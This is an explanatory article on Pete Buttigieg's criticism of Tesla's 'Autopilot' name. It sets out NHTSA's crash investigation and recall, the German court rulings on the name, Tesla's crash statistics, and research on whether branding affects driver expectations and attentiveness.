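# Pete Buttigieg's objection to the name "Autopilot" for Tesla's driver-assistance system

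## What did Buttigieg say about the name, and what could he do about it?

In two interviews in the spring of 2023, Pete Buttigieg, US Secretary of Transportation from 2021 to 2025, objected to the name Autopilot for Tesla's driver-assistance system. Bloomberg reported the first interview, on 13 March, in *Tesla Autopilot Doesn't Live Up to Its Name, Buttigieg Says* (2023). He said he "wouldn't call something 'Autopilot'" if the manual requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road all the time. He added that he was speaking "at a common sense level" and that he thought the name was a concern. He made the same point in a May interview, which the Associated Press reported in *Tesla shouldn't call driving system Autopilot because humans are still in control*, this time contrasting the name with the "fine print" that requires hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

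When Buttigieg said this, his department was investigating crashes involving Autopilot, but he told Bloomberg that the investigations did not cover marketing language. That is mostly because of how the US government divides authority.

### What Autopilot did, and what it left to the driver

In 2023 Autopilot came standard on new Teslas. It could keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. Tesla also sold a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which could handle most driving tasks, including on city streets. As many as 400,000 owners were trying FSD on public roads, according to the Associated Press. (Tesla now sells it in the US as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".) Tesla told owners using either system to be ready to intervene at any moment.

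The engineering body SAE classifies this arrangement as Level 2 driving automation, in which a system steers and controls speed at the same time while a human supervises at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in Buttigieg's department that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, uses much the same definition. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) described a Level 2 system as one that can handle steering and speed at once "under some circumstances", with a human driver who stays fully engaged. The level depends on who is responsible for the driving, not how well the system drives, so the human would still be the driver even if a Level 2 car drove well for a thousand miles.

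Tesla itself classed Autopilot as Level 2 and told buyers on its website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Buttigieg and Tesla therefore agreed that drivers had to supervise the system. They had still to settle whether a system that needs supervision could fairly be called "Autopilot", and Tesla did not immediately answer the Associated Press on this question.

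### From "I don't care what it's called" to "a concern"

Fourteen months before the Bloomberg interview, Buttigieg had said that he did not care about the name.

Earlier, in September 2021, he gave a speech to the technology conference TechCrunch Disrupt, which his department published as Buttigieg's *Transcript* (2021). In it, he described a new federal order requiring companies to report crashes involving either driver assistance or full automation, but he did not mention Tesla or Autopilot.

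The name came up in January 2022 on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in *Pete Buttigieg wants to have vision tests for self-driving cars* (2022). The interviewer remarked that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, thumbed his nose at regulators, and asked whether the company needed a broader look. Buttigieg answered without naming Tesla. He said anything a person could buy was "a driver assistance technology, not a driver replacement technology", and added, "I don't care what it's called." He wanted his department to be crystal clear about that "even if companies are not", a general complaint about how companies talk. The Tesla news site Tesla North noted in its headline that he had not named the company, *Pete Buttigieg Still Avoids Mentioning Tesla in Interview* (2022).

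He said much the same that autumn, this time naming the product: "I don't care what they call these things, Autopilot or Self-Driving or whatever". He added that no car on sale at a dealer let its driver stop paying attention. The remarks appear in *U.S. In 'Valley Of Death'*, an article on the car site Jalopnik. They almost certainly come from a conversation on 24 October 2022 with Heather Landy, executive editor of the business site Quartz, at the New York office of its publisher, G/O Media. The Quartz article on that conversation omits the naming remark, but the two articles share whole sentences, including his comparison of American road deaths to growing up in a war.

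Buttigieg used the phrase "valley of death," which appears in Jalopnik's headline, to describe the stage between ordinary cars and fully automated ones. He said the technology might make things worse at that stage, especially if people treat an assistance system as though it replaced the driver.

Buttigieg's 2022 and 2023 remarks are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. In 2022 he said he didn't care what the system was called, which was advice to drivers to ignore the label because no label changes what the car can do. In 2023 he said he wouldn't call it Autopilot, which was a criticism of Tesla for choosing the name. The advice also supports the criticism, since a name that the transportation secretary has to keep telling people to ignore is probably not a very good one.

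Still, Buttigieg seems to have first objected to the name itself in March 2023. In the 2021 speech and the two 2022 interviews, he talked about what the cars can do and did not object to the name.

Carscoops' *Pete Buttigieg Takes Issue With Autopilot Name While Praising Tesla's EV Push* reports that, just before objecting to the name in the March interview, Buttigieg said Tesla had done "undeniably extraordinary work" in speeding up the manufacture of electric cars and that its competitors were racing to keep up. He compared his job to a baseball umpire's, calling balls and strikes, and used the same comparison with the Associated Press in May. In February 2023, NHTSA had already pressed Tesla into recalling nearly 363,000 vehicles with FSD because the system could break traffic laws, for instance by going straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane.

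In the May interview, he also stressed that no vehicle on sale could drive itself. The month before, Musk had said he thought Tesla would reach full self-driving that year, a forecast he had been making for several years.

In February 2024 a video spread of a Tesla driver who appeared to be wearing Apple's new Vision Pro headset and gesturing at a virtual display with both hands off the wheel. Buttigieg replied to it on X. Reuters' *Viral videos of Tesla drivers using VR headsets prompt US government alarm* (2024) quotes his post in full. It was a reminder that all the driver-assistance systems then available needed a human "in control and fully engaged in the driving task". CBS News introduced the post with the words "despite their names", but Buttigieg himself did not mention names in it. The post is closer to his message of 2022 than to his objection of 2023.

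Since leaving office, Buttigieg has talked about self-driving cars at least twice, and he doesn't appear to have returned to the name either time. In October 2025, the hosts of All-In, a technology and politics podcast, asked him about driverless taxis. He said that at least some self-driving technology was already safer than human drivers, and that he had been cautious as a regulator because a handful of well-publicized failures could turn the public against it (All-In, *Pete Buttigieg*, self-driving section). He appeared at the Detroit Auto Show on 14 January 2026 (Michigan Public, *Buttigieg*, 2026) and said there that a typical automated vehicle "is safer than you or I would be" (Livengood, *Buttigieg*, Detroit News).

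Buttigieg's praise in Detroit was for vehicles that replace the driver, such as the taxis that Alphabet's company Waymo runs. It didn't retract his complaint about the name "Autopilot", which was about a system that only assists the driver. He had insisted on the difference between assisting a driver and replacing one since at least January 2022.

### The investigation he kept apart from the name

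By March 2023 NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot for nineteen months. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes. The evaluation initially covered 765,000 vehicles, according to the Reuters report *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* (Shepardson, 2022). In June 2022 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 830,000 vehicles, almost every car Tesla had sold in the US since the start of the 2014 model year.

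An engineering analysis is a step NHTSA has to take before it can seek a recall. It is also the last stage of an investigation, and in most cases the agency decides within a year whether to seek a recall or close the file, as Fortune (2022) explained at the time. Buttigieg was therefore speaking when a decision was nearly due, which may be part of why he was so careful about the investigation's scope. (NHTSA closed the analysis only after Tesla had recalled Autopilot, in December 2023.)

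*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA's upgrade document, shows what the agency already knew about sixteen crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

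More detailed data was available for eleven of the sixteen cars. None of the eleven drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before the collision, though all eleven cars had registered hands on the steering wheel. Nine of the cars gave no visual or audible warning about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during the final stretch on Autopilot.

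Buttigieg named two duties, keeping hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and Tesla's cars were checking for the first. These drivers seem to have passed that check and still not reacted to a stopped emergency vehicle in front of them. NHTSA also inferred that drivers may have been complying with Tesla's engagement system as designed.

The agency also reviewed 191 crashes of more varied kinds. It set aside 85 because an external factor, such as another vehicle, had played a part or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be the driver's failure to respond adequately. In about a quarter, it appeared to be use of the system in conditions where the owner's manual warns of limits, such as rain, ice or roads other than limited-access highways.

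NHTSA wrote that misuse by a driver does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. The engineering analysis would therefore examine whether Autopilot was adding to the risk "by undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

NHTSA wrote about design and operation, and its plan for the analysis lists vehicle controls, driver-engagement technology and human factors, but not the product's name. One could argue that the name falls within the agency's authority, because if a name leads people to expect too much, the resulting misuse is foreseeable, and NHTSA deals with foreseeable misuse. Buttigieg didn't make that argument. He told Bloomberg that his remark was "not saying anything about the NHTSA scope of investigation".

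The Associated Press reported in May 2023 that NHTSA had sent investigative teams to more than 30 crashes since 2016, and that the crashes under investigation had killed at least 14 people. This is a different and wider set than the sixteen crashes, in which the agency had counted one death. It includes collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and semi trailers, and cars running FSD as well as Autopilot. Investigators suspected that one of the systems was on in these crashes, but that does not establish that it was on or that it caused them.

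### Who could act on a name

Buttigieg had said on Decoder that in the United States, the states regulate drivers and the federal government regulates cars. He called this division unofficial and a simplification, and he was already worried about where it breaks down. On another occasion, he said the split works only until "the vehicle is the driver", as Byington reported in *DOT, Congress Push Each Other to Do More on Automated Vehicles*.

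A product name is something a company tells its customers, so it falls under the law on deception rather than the rules on vehicle defects or driver conduct. The obvious federal body to enforce that law is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

In 2018, after two fatal crashes, two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the FTC to investigate how Tesla advertised Autopilot. In August 2021, within days of NHTSA opening its investigation, Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey wrote in a letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, published by Blumenthal's office, that Tesla's marketing had "repeatedly overstated the capabilities of its vehicles". They urged the commission to investigate both Autopilot and FSD and to take enforcement action. An FTC spokesman told Roll Call (2021) that the commission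 had received the letter but would not comment further. The FTC had brought no public case over the name by the time Buttigieg spoke in 2023.

Roll Call also reported that in 2018, under an earlier secretary, NHTSA sent Musk a cease-and-desist letter over his claims about the safety of Tesla's vehicles and asked the FTC to investigate whether those claims were unfair or deceptive. The name Autopilot is a somewhat different matter from those safety claims, but the episode shows that the department could refer a complaint to the FTC even though it had no power over marketing itself. Buttigieg mentioned no such referral in either interview.

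The Justice Department was the other federal route. Bloomberg had reported in October 2022 that prosecutors were looking into whether Tesla had made misleading statements about what Autopilot could do. Bloomberg's March 2023 article said the department claimed authority over naming, and Carscoops went further, saying it could force a change of name. Both claims seem too strong. Prosecutors can charge a company with misleading people, and a name might be part of the evidence, but they don't approve or reject names as a regulator might. Early in 2023 Tesla told investors that, as far as it knew, no agency in any ongoing investigation had concluded that it had done wrong. In May the Associated Press reported only that the Justice Department had asked for documents about Autopilot and FSD, and prosecutors had brought no charge over the name by then.

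That left the states, which have their own advertising laws and license the companies that make and sell cars. A state can therefore threaten a company's permission to do business there. Buttigieg alluded to this in May, when he spoke of "states and other regulatory entities on the marketing side" and described his own department as watching vehicle safety. This was a fair description of who had the power, since the name change in 2026 resulted from a case that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had brought.

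### Two claims in one remark

People have taken Buttigieg's remark to mean two things, and the evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

The first claim is that the name misdescribes the product. Checking this requires knowing what the system does, what Tesla requires of the driver, and what ordinary people understand by "autopilot". The name could be wrong even if every Tesla owner had read the manual and driven impeccably, and nobody had crashed.

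The second claim is that the name makes people drive less attentively. A mismatch between the name and the manual doesn't establish that. A driver may know that Autopilot needs watching and stop watching anyway, because the car has steered itself without trouble for the past hour. That driver would presumably have done the same if the button had said "Lane Assist".

In 2023, Buttigieg made the first claim, though calling the name "a concern" leans toward the second. He did not blame the name for any deaths, but readers could easily think he had, because the Associated Press put his remark next to a count of them. He came closest to the second claim in October 2022, when he warned about people who treat assistance as replacement, but he dismissed the issue of the name in that same interview.

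NHTSA's crash data could not have shown Buttigieg a link between the name and the crashes. Every car in the sixteen crashes had a Tesla system sold as Autopilot, so there was no differently named system for comparison. The agency had also asked twelve other manufacturers for data on their Level 2 systems, but those systems differ from Autopilot in many ways besides their names.

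## How did Tesla defend the name?

Neither Tesla nor Musk appears to have ever responded to Buttigieg's criticism. The Associated Press got no immediate response from Tesla in May 2023. *Tesla Autopilot Name Lacks "Common Sense," Says Top US Regulator* (Dnistran, 2023), which covered the March interview for the car site InsideEVs, included only Tesla's standing disclaimer as a counterpoint. *Tesla Autopilot Driving Software Should Be Named Something Else* (Stumpf, 2023) reported no reply to the May interview either.

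Musk did not usually ignore the department. In October 2021 NHTSA appointed Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineering professor and former naval officer, as senior adviser for safety. In 2019 she had written that Autopilot "easily causes mode confusion, is unreliable and unsafe" (mode confusion means losing track of what the automation is doing and what it has left to the driver). Musk tweeted that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla". Buttigieg told reporters, "He's welcome to call me if he's concerned," according to Fox Business' *Buttigieg invites Elon Musk to chat after he claims NHTSA adviser pick*. *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt* (Hetzner, 2021) explained that older resentment lay behind the quarrel. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a parts supplier that listed Tesla as a possible competitor, and the White House had held a summit on electric vehicles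 without inviting Tesla. The dispute was about her appointment and the government's fairness to the company, and it came seventeen months before Buttigieg first objected to the name, so it can't count as a reply to that objection.

Tesla had been defending the name against other critics since at least 2016, though, and its case has to come from those older disputes.

### The comparison with aircraft

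In October 2016 Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, wrote to Tesla asking it to stop using "the misleading term Autopilot". Electrek (2016) quotes Tesla's reply that the aerospace industry had used the word in the same sense for decades, to describe "a support system that operates under the direct supervision" of a human pilot. IBTimes UK's *Tesla must scrap 'misleading' Autopilot name, says German transport minister* reports that a spokesperson added that "just as in an airplane, when used properly", Autopilot reduced the driver's workload and made driving safer. Fortune (2016) reported that the Dutch agency that had approved the system for use across Europe was also concerned that the name could mislead, but its spokeswoman wasn't sure the agency would act.

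Musk gave a shorter version on 14 July 2020, the day a Munich court ruled against Tesla's German advertising. "Tesla Autopilot was literally named after the term used in aviation," he tweeted.

This is a fair account of how aircraft work. An airliner's autopilot doesn't replace the crew, and someone in the cockpit remains responsible for the flight. Jalopnik's *Tesla Has To Stop Misleading Germans With 'Autopilot'* gives the usual answer, that pilots get far more training than drivers. Pilots learn what the autopilot in a particular aircraft can and can't do, so they don't have to infer much from the name. Most car buyers have had no such training, and the name is one of the first things they learn about the system. In using the phrase "when used properly", Tesla assumes that drivers have the knowledge pilots get from training.

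In the Munich case, the Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded German body that sues companies over unfair competition, complained in 2019 about the web page where customers configured and ordered a Model 3. In the judgment, LG München I's *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), the judges agreed with Musk that the name would make people think of aircraft, but held that this made it worse. In their view, people believe an aircraft's autopilot can fly parts of the journey with no human intervention needed. They supported this with a Wikipedia extract that Tesla itself had submitted, according to which the pilot is then free to concentrate on other tasks.

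So the comparison with aircraft autopilots helps Tesla only with buyers who know how pilots use them, and it may well mislead everyone else.

Tesla's lawyers seem to have seen the problem, because they had argued the opposite of what Musk tweeted. They told the court that buyers don't connect the word with aviation when they see it on a car, and take it as a general term for driver assistance. Musk and the lawyers could both be right, since he was talking about where the name came from and they were talking about what customers understand by it. But if customers don't think of aircraft, they can't learn from the name's aviation origin that they need to keep watching the road.

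The lawyers' version has some support. They submitted competitors' advertising to the court, and other car makers do use similar names. Stumpf lists Nissan's ProPilot, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Volvo's Ride Pilot. The judges were not persuaded. They considered themselves potential Tesla customers and said that, in their own experience of cars, they had never come across "Autopilot" as a general term for driver assistance.

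Musk also asked in his tweet, "what about Autobahn!?" Presumably he meant that "Auto" is German for "car", and that nobody expects an Autobahn to do the driving. It's a decent joke about the ruling, because the judges had also argued from the word's parts, reading "auto" as short for "automatic". But it doesn't answer their argument from aviation, which relied on the same association that Musk had just confirmed.

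### The warnings around the name

Tesla's other main defence was that it tells drivers to pay attention. It said in 2016 that it had always made this clear to customers. In Munich, its lawyers pointed to a notice on the order page, explanations elsewhere on the website, the owner's manual, the car's touchscreen and the briefing customers get when they collect the car.

Buttigieg's remark about the fine print applies to this kind of defence, whether or not he had Tesla's lawyers in mind. If the fine print has to correct what the name suggests, a company that cites it concedes that the name needed correcting. That is a good reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that anyone is misled. People learn what many loosely named products do from information other than the name. Two Munich courts disagreed about whether Tesla's customers had learned what Autopilot does.

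The regional court found the notice on the order page too confusing to help. In it, Tesla told customers that the "currently activated" features needed active supervision and didn't allow autonomous operation, but didn't make clear which features those were. Tesla then mentioned "autonomy features" that would first need billions of kilometres of evidence, which left readers unsure whether their car already had some of them. It also said that legal approval might take longer depending on "Rechtsprechung", which means case law and is apparently a mistranslation of the English "jurisdiction". The judges objected that this made approval sound like something the courts grant.

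They discounted the other warnings because the order page didn't direct customers to the explanations elsewhere on the site, and the manual, the touchscreen and the briefing all come after the sale.

That last reason makes sense in a case about advertising but doesn't apply to driving, because a touchscreen warning that comes too late for someone deciding whether to buy the car can still reach a driver before they set off. German law also required only a sufficient danger of misleading customers, so the Wettbewerbszentrale didn't have to show that anyone had been misled. The judgment therefore supports the claim that the name misdescribes the product. It offers very little evidence about whether the name makes people drive less attentively, although the judges did cite the danger to road safety as a reason for demanding clearer notices.

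Tesla also presented a survey in which 98% of respondents said that "Autopilot" did not make them think the car could drive fully autonomously. The court gave it no weight because all the respondents drove Teslas. It may have been the survey that Tesla published in November 2016 in answer to the German government. Korosec (2016), in *Tesla to Germany*, reported that the 2016 survey covered 675 German owners and that, according to Tesla, 98% of them understood what Autopilot could and couldn't do. The court's objection seems right for a case about advertising, because advertising has to be clear to people who, unlike owners, haven't had the briefing or used the car.

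Tesla agreed that the system was Level 2 and argued that no reasonable customer would take the name as a promise of autonomy. But it also told the court that its cars' cameras, sensors and computer already made them capable, in principle, of driving completely on their own. This did not help its case, because a customer who had heard that from Tesla could hardly be blamed for reading "Autopilot" the way the judges did.

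The regional court banned Tesla from advertising with the word "Autopilot" as it appeared on the order page, and with the German name for FSD, which translates as "full potential for autonomous driving". Each violation could cost Tesla up to €250,000. Tesla appealed, and in October 2021 Munich's higher regional court mostly sided with the company.

The appeal court accepted Tesla's argument that the name should be read in context. According to Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site drawing on the trade publication Teslamag, the court found that the website's intended readers understand that the cars are neither able nor allowed to drive autonomously in Germany. Tesla lost on some of its promises about future features, such as automatic driving in cities, but it had already removed that wording from its site. According to Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing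 Lawsuit In Germany*, Tesla also had to give an expected date for a feature instead of promising it merely "by the end of the year".

The Wettbewerbszentrale tried to take the case further, and the Federal Court of Justice turned it away on 28 July 2022, according to Reuters' *German court lets Tesla ads continue referring to autonomous driving* (2022). That made the appeal ruling final. The federal court had only refused to let a further appeal go ahead, so it did not itself decide that the name was accurate. (On the same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed its own complaints about Tesla's advertising, which went rather differently.)

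Tesla's best support for the name is the appeal ruling in the Munich case, which accounts that stop at July 2020 leave out. A higher court considered the word in context and found that customers could understand it. But the finding was about people reading Tesla's website, and someone who borrows a Tesla or buys one second-hand may know the name without having seen the page. Buttigieg was also not making a legal argument, and a lawful name can still be a poor choice.

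### The crash figures

In the United States, Tesla also had to defend the name to Senator Edward Markey, who later joined in asking the FTC to investigate the company's marketing. On 24 January 2020, after his office had reviewed the system, Markey urged Tesla to rename it. He said Autopilot had "an inherently misleading name" and was open to dangerous misuse, as Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters. He thought the dangers could be overcome and wanted "rebranding and remarketing the system to reduce misuse".

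Tesla set out its side in a five-page letter to Markey dated 20 December 2019, five weeks before he went public. The company described its measures to keep drivers engaged, including new warnings to reduce the risk of running red lights and stop signs through "temporary driver inattention". Tesla thus acknowledged that drivers sometimes stop paying attention, but it did not concede that the name contributed to this.

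Tesla also argued in the letter that Autopilot made its customers safer. Since 2018, it wrote, its cars had crashed about 60% to 80% less often per mile with Autopilot engaged. "Our customers are safer using Autopilot than not using Autopilot," it concluded, in a passage quoted by Beene (2020) in *Tesla Should Rebrand 'Flawed' Autopilot System, Senator Urges*. Tesla was still making this kind of argument when Buttigieg spoke in March 2023, by then citing one crash for every 4.85 million miles on Autopilot, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *US Transport Secretary criticizes naming of Tesla Autopilot*.

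These figures are skewed by where people use Autopilot. Tesla meant it for limited-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, whoever is driving.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on city streets, and Autopilot doesn't change either rate. If drivers use Autopilot only on highways, it records one crash per 4 million miles. If they split their miles without it evenly between highways and streets, they crash once per 1.6 million miles. Autopilot then appears to cut crashes by 60%, the bottom of the range in Tesla's letter, even though it has no effect on safety.

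Tesla's system may still have had a real advantage, but a useless system could produce the same raw figures if people mostly switched it on where driving is easy. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas, as the letter did, at least removes most of the differences between makes of car. Comparing the 4.85 million miles with the average for all American cars would reintroduce them, because Teslas are newer than average and have newer safety equipment. Their owners probably differ from the average driver as well. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

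Crash counts also depend on how they treat cases where the driver switched the system off, or it handed back control, just before impact. In a more recent letter about FSD, Senator Markey's office asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's practice of looking back only five seconds for a disengagement, when the federal crash-reporting order uses thirty. It also asked whether Tesla's automatic data might miss crashes that damage the car's communications. For Autopilot, the shorter window may not have mattered much in crashes like the sixteen NHTSA examined, where the system disengaged, on average, just before impact. It would matter more if a driver took over and crashed ten seconds later.

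Even perfect crash figures would not settle the argument about the name, because they measure how the car and a supervising driver perform together. Buttigieg objected that the name leaves out the supervision. His objection would be just as strong if Autopilot halved the number of crashes but still needed someone watching the road.

The figures don't show that the name is harmless either. Like NHTSA's crash data, they include no similar system sold under another name, so they can't separate the name's effect from that of the steering assistance. Autopilot could prevent many crashes while its name caused a few, and the overall figures would still look good for Tesla.

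## Does the name make drivers pay less attention?

There is fairly good evidence that the name Autopilot makes people expect too much of the system, but much less that it makes them drive less attentively. That's mostly because nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment of giving people the same car and instructions, changing only the system's name, and recording how well they watch the road, though a few researchers have come close.

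### What people infer from the word alone

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, ran a national telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Interviewers gave each driver two of the names, picked at random, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. They did not mention car brands or describe what the systems did, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

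About 800 people answered for each name. Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, gave the share who thought each activity safe:

| Activity | Autopilot | ProPilot Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
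| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The fifteen-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist on hands-off driving is almost certainly real, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points in groups of this size. Few people approved of the most dangerous activities under any name, but about twice as many did for Autopilot as for the other names. Teoh (2020) concluded in *What's in a name?* that Autopilot had the strongest effect of the five names.

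This is good evidence for the claim that the name misdescribes the product. Nearly half the respondents inferred from the word that they could let go of the wheel, and Tesla's manual tells drivers not to. (The names misled people in the other direction too. Super Cruise, from General Motors, was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-off driving, and only 27% thought that would be safe.)

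Teoh's survey is weak evidence about attention, because Teoh asked people what they thought was safe, not what they did, and few of them had driven a car with a driver-assistance system. Someone who buys a Tesla will also learn about Autopilot from the manual, the touchscreen and driving the car.

The name "Autopilot" also had a reputation by 2018. Interviewers didn't mention Tesla, but many respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, and had probably heard stories about Teslas driving themselves. If Tesla had sold the same system as "DriveAssist" and received the same press, that name might have gained some of the same associations. Tesla disputed the survey and cited its own research, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*.

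### What regular users do

IIHS researchers later surveyed regular users of these systems by phone and online between January and November 2021, including 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) reported in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* that 42% of the Autopilot users were comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision, compared with 53% of the Super Cruise users and 12% of the ProPILOT Assist users.

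Among the Autopilot users, 44% also admitted to texting at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 18% when driving without it. For keeping both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds, the figures were 40% and 14%.

These answers are about behavior, so they are more relevant to safety than Teoh's, but the owners chose their cars, and the cars differ in much more than the system's name. If the name were the main influence, one would expect the systems to rank roughly as they did among Teoh's respondents, but they didn't. ProPilot Assist came second to Autopilot in Teoh's question about hands-off driving, yet its users were by far the most cautious. Super Cruise users were the most comfortable with an unsupervised car.

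The systems' design explains part of this. General Motors lets Super Cruise drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it's no surprise that they do. But Tesla, like Nissan, required hands on the wheel, and its customers still answered more like Cadillac's than like Nissan's. The name could have contributed, as could Tesla's advertising, the way its cars steer, or the kind of person who buys them.

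Tesla's customers seem to have differed from the other two groups. A quarter of them were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise group, and 71% were men, compared with 52% of the ProPILOT Assist group. Nine per cent said they at least sometimes used a laptop or tablet while driving with Autopilot switched off, more than double the share in either of the other groups. The name is very unlikely to have caused that difference, because the system was off.

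The comparison may also be skewed because two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online and nine-tenths of the Super Cruise owners answered by phone. People may admit more on a web form than to an interviewer.

### One Cadillac under two names

The best experiment so far comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity associated with the American motoring clubs. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, trained 90 people who had never driven with a Level 2 system to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its logos covered. They told half the participants that the system was called DriveAssist and gave them materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. They told the other half that it was called AutonoDrive and gave them materials that emphasized what it could do. Both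 sets of materials contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

Participants answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway. After training, all but two of the 90 understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Even so, in each of the eight scenarios that the researchers described, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision. The car probably couldn't have handled most of those scenarios alone. The group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual while using the system.

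So people can know that they have to supervise a system and still overestimate it. Buttigieg objected that the name contradicts the fine print, but the branding seems to have affected these participants even though they understood the fine print.

On the road, the AutonoDrive group kept their hands away from the wheel for 88% of the time sampled, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. Their feet were away from the pedals for 70% of the time, compared with 54%. These differences reflect confidence more than inattention, because Super Cruise allows hands-off driving and someone with their hands in their lap may be watching the road carefully. Singer and Jenness didn't compare where the two groups looked.

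The researchers came closest to measuring attention at the eastern end of the route, where the system handed back control without advance notice. There, 23% of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. But the analysis included only 76 people, and at the four-second cutoff the researchers used for their statistical test, the difference between the groups could easily have been chance. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for the instruction.

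A larger problem is that Singer and Jenness changed much more than the name. The AutonoDrive video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. For participants who got a live demonstration, the researcher threw up his hands to show "no hands" and personally vouched for the system. Singer and Jenness say they can't tell how much of the effect came from the name. They tested something closer to a whole marketing campaign, which may be a fair model of how people learn about a Tesla, but a regulator can't use the results to predict what would happen if the company changed only the name.

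One result does concern the name itself. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that a misleading name may influence even people who recognize that it exaggerates. That's possible, but they compared group averages, so the people who recognized the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the car.

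A 2018 German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler measured drivers' attention. Drivers who had read an introduction written to build trust in the system spent longer looking away from the road, responded more slowly in an emergency and crashed more often than drivers who had read one that discouraged trust. What people hear about a system beforehand can therefore affect how closely they watch it. But the researchers varied the whole introduction, not just the name, and the simulated car had a Level 3 system, which, unlike Autopilot, doesn't need constant supervision.

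Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed videos of dashboard displays to 37 employees of Germany's federal highway research institute. One group saw plain names such as "Assisted Mode", along with written reminders of the driver's role. The other saw marketing-style names, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Pilot Cruise", and no reminders. The group with plain names answered 73% of the questions about the driver's role correctly, compared with 50% for the other group. The groups didn't differ significantly on whether the driver may do things such as nap or watch a film. More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them, so the names may not account for most of the difference. Nobody drove in the study, so it didn't measure attention at the wheel, although the institute planned to use the same displays in a road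 study.

### The recall and what NHTSA concluded

NHTSA had detailed data from real crashes, which the survey researchers lacked. Its investigation led Tesla to recall 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. The recall covered every model with any version of Autopilot.

The alleged defect was in how the cars supervised their drivers. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla's filing stated that the "prominence and scope" of Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. Tesla didn't change the name, and the remedy didn't require it to.

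NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, having reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, either because Autopilot wasn't on, another vehicle was at fault, the crash was otherwise irrelevant or there was too little data. In 111 of the remaining 467, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and in 145 the car had lost grip, for instance on a wet road. The other 211, in which 14 people died, were collisions with something in the car's path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.

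According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where they could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had nonetheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement.

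This is strong evidence that inattentive drivers were crashing while using Autopilot. It can't show how common inattention was, because drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash aren't in the data. It also can't show by itself why these drivers weren't paying attention. To explain that, NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver attention with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off if the driver adjusted the wheel, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

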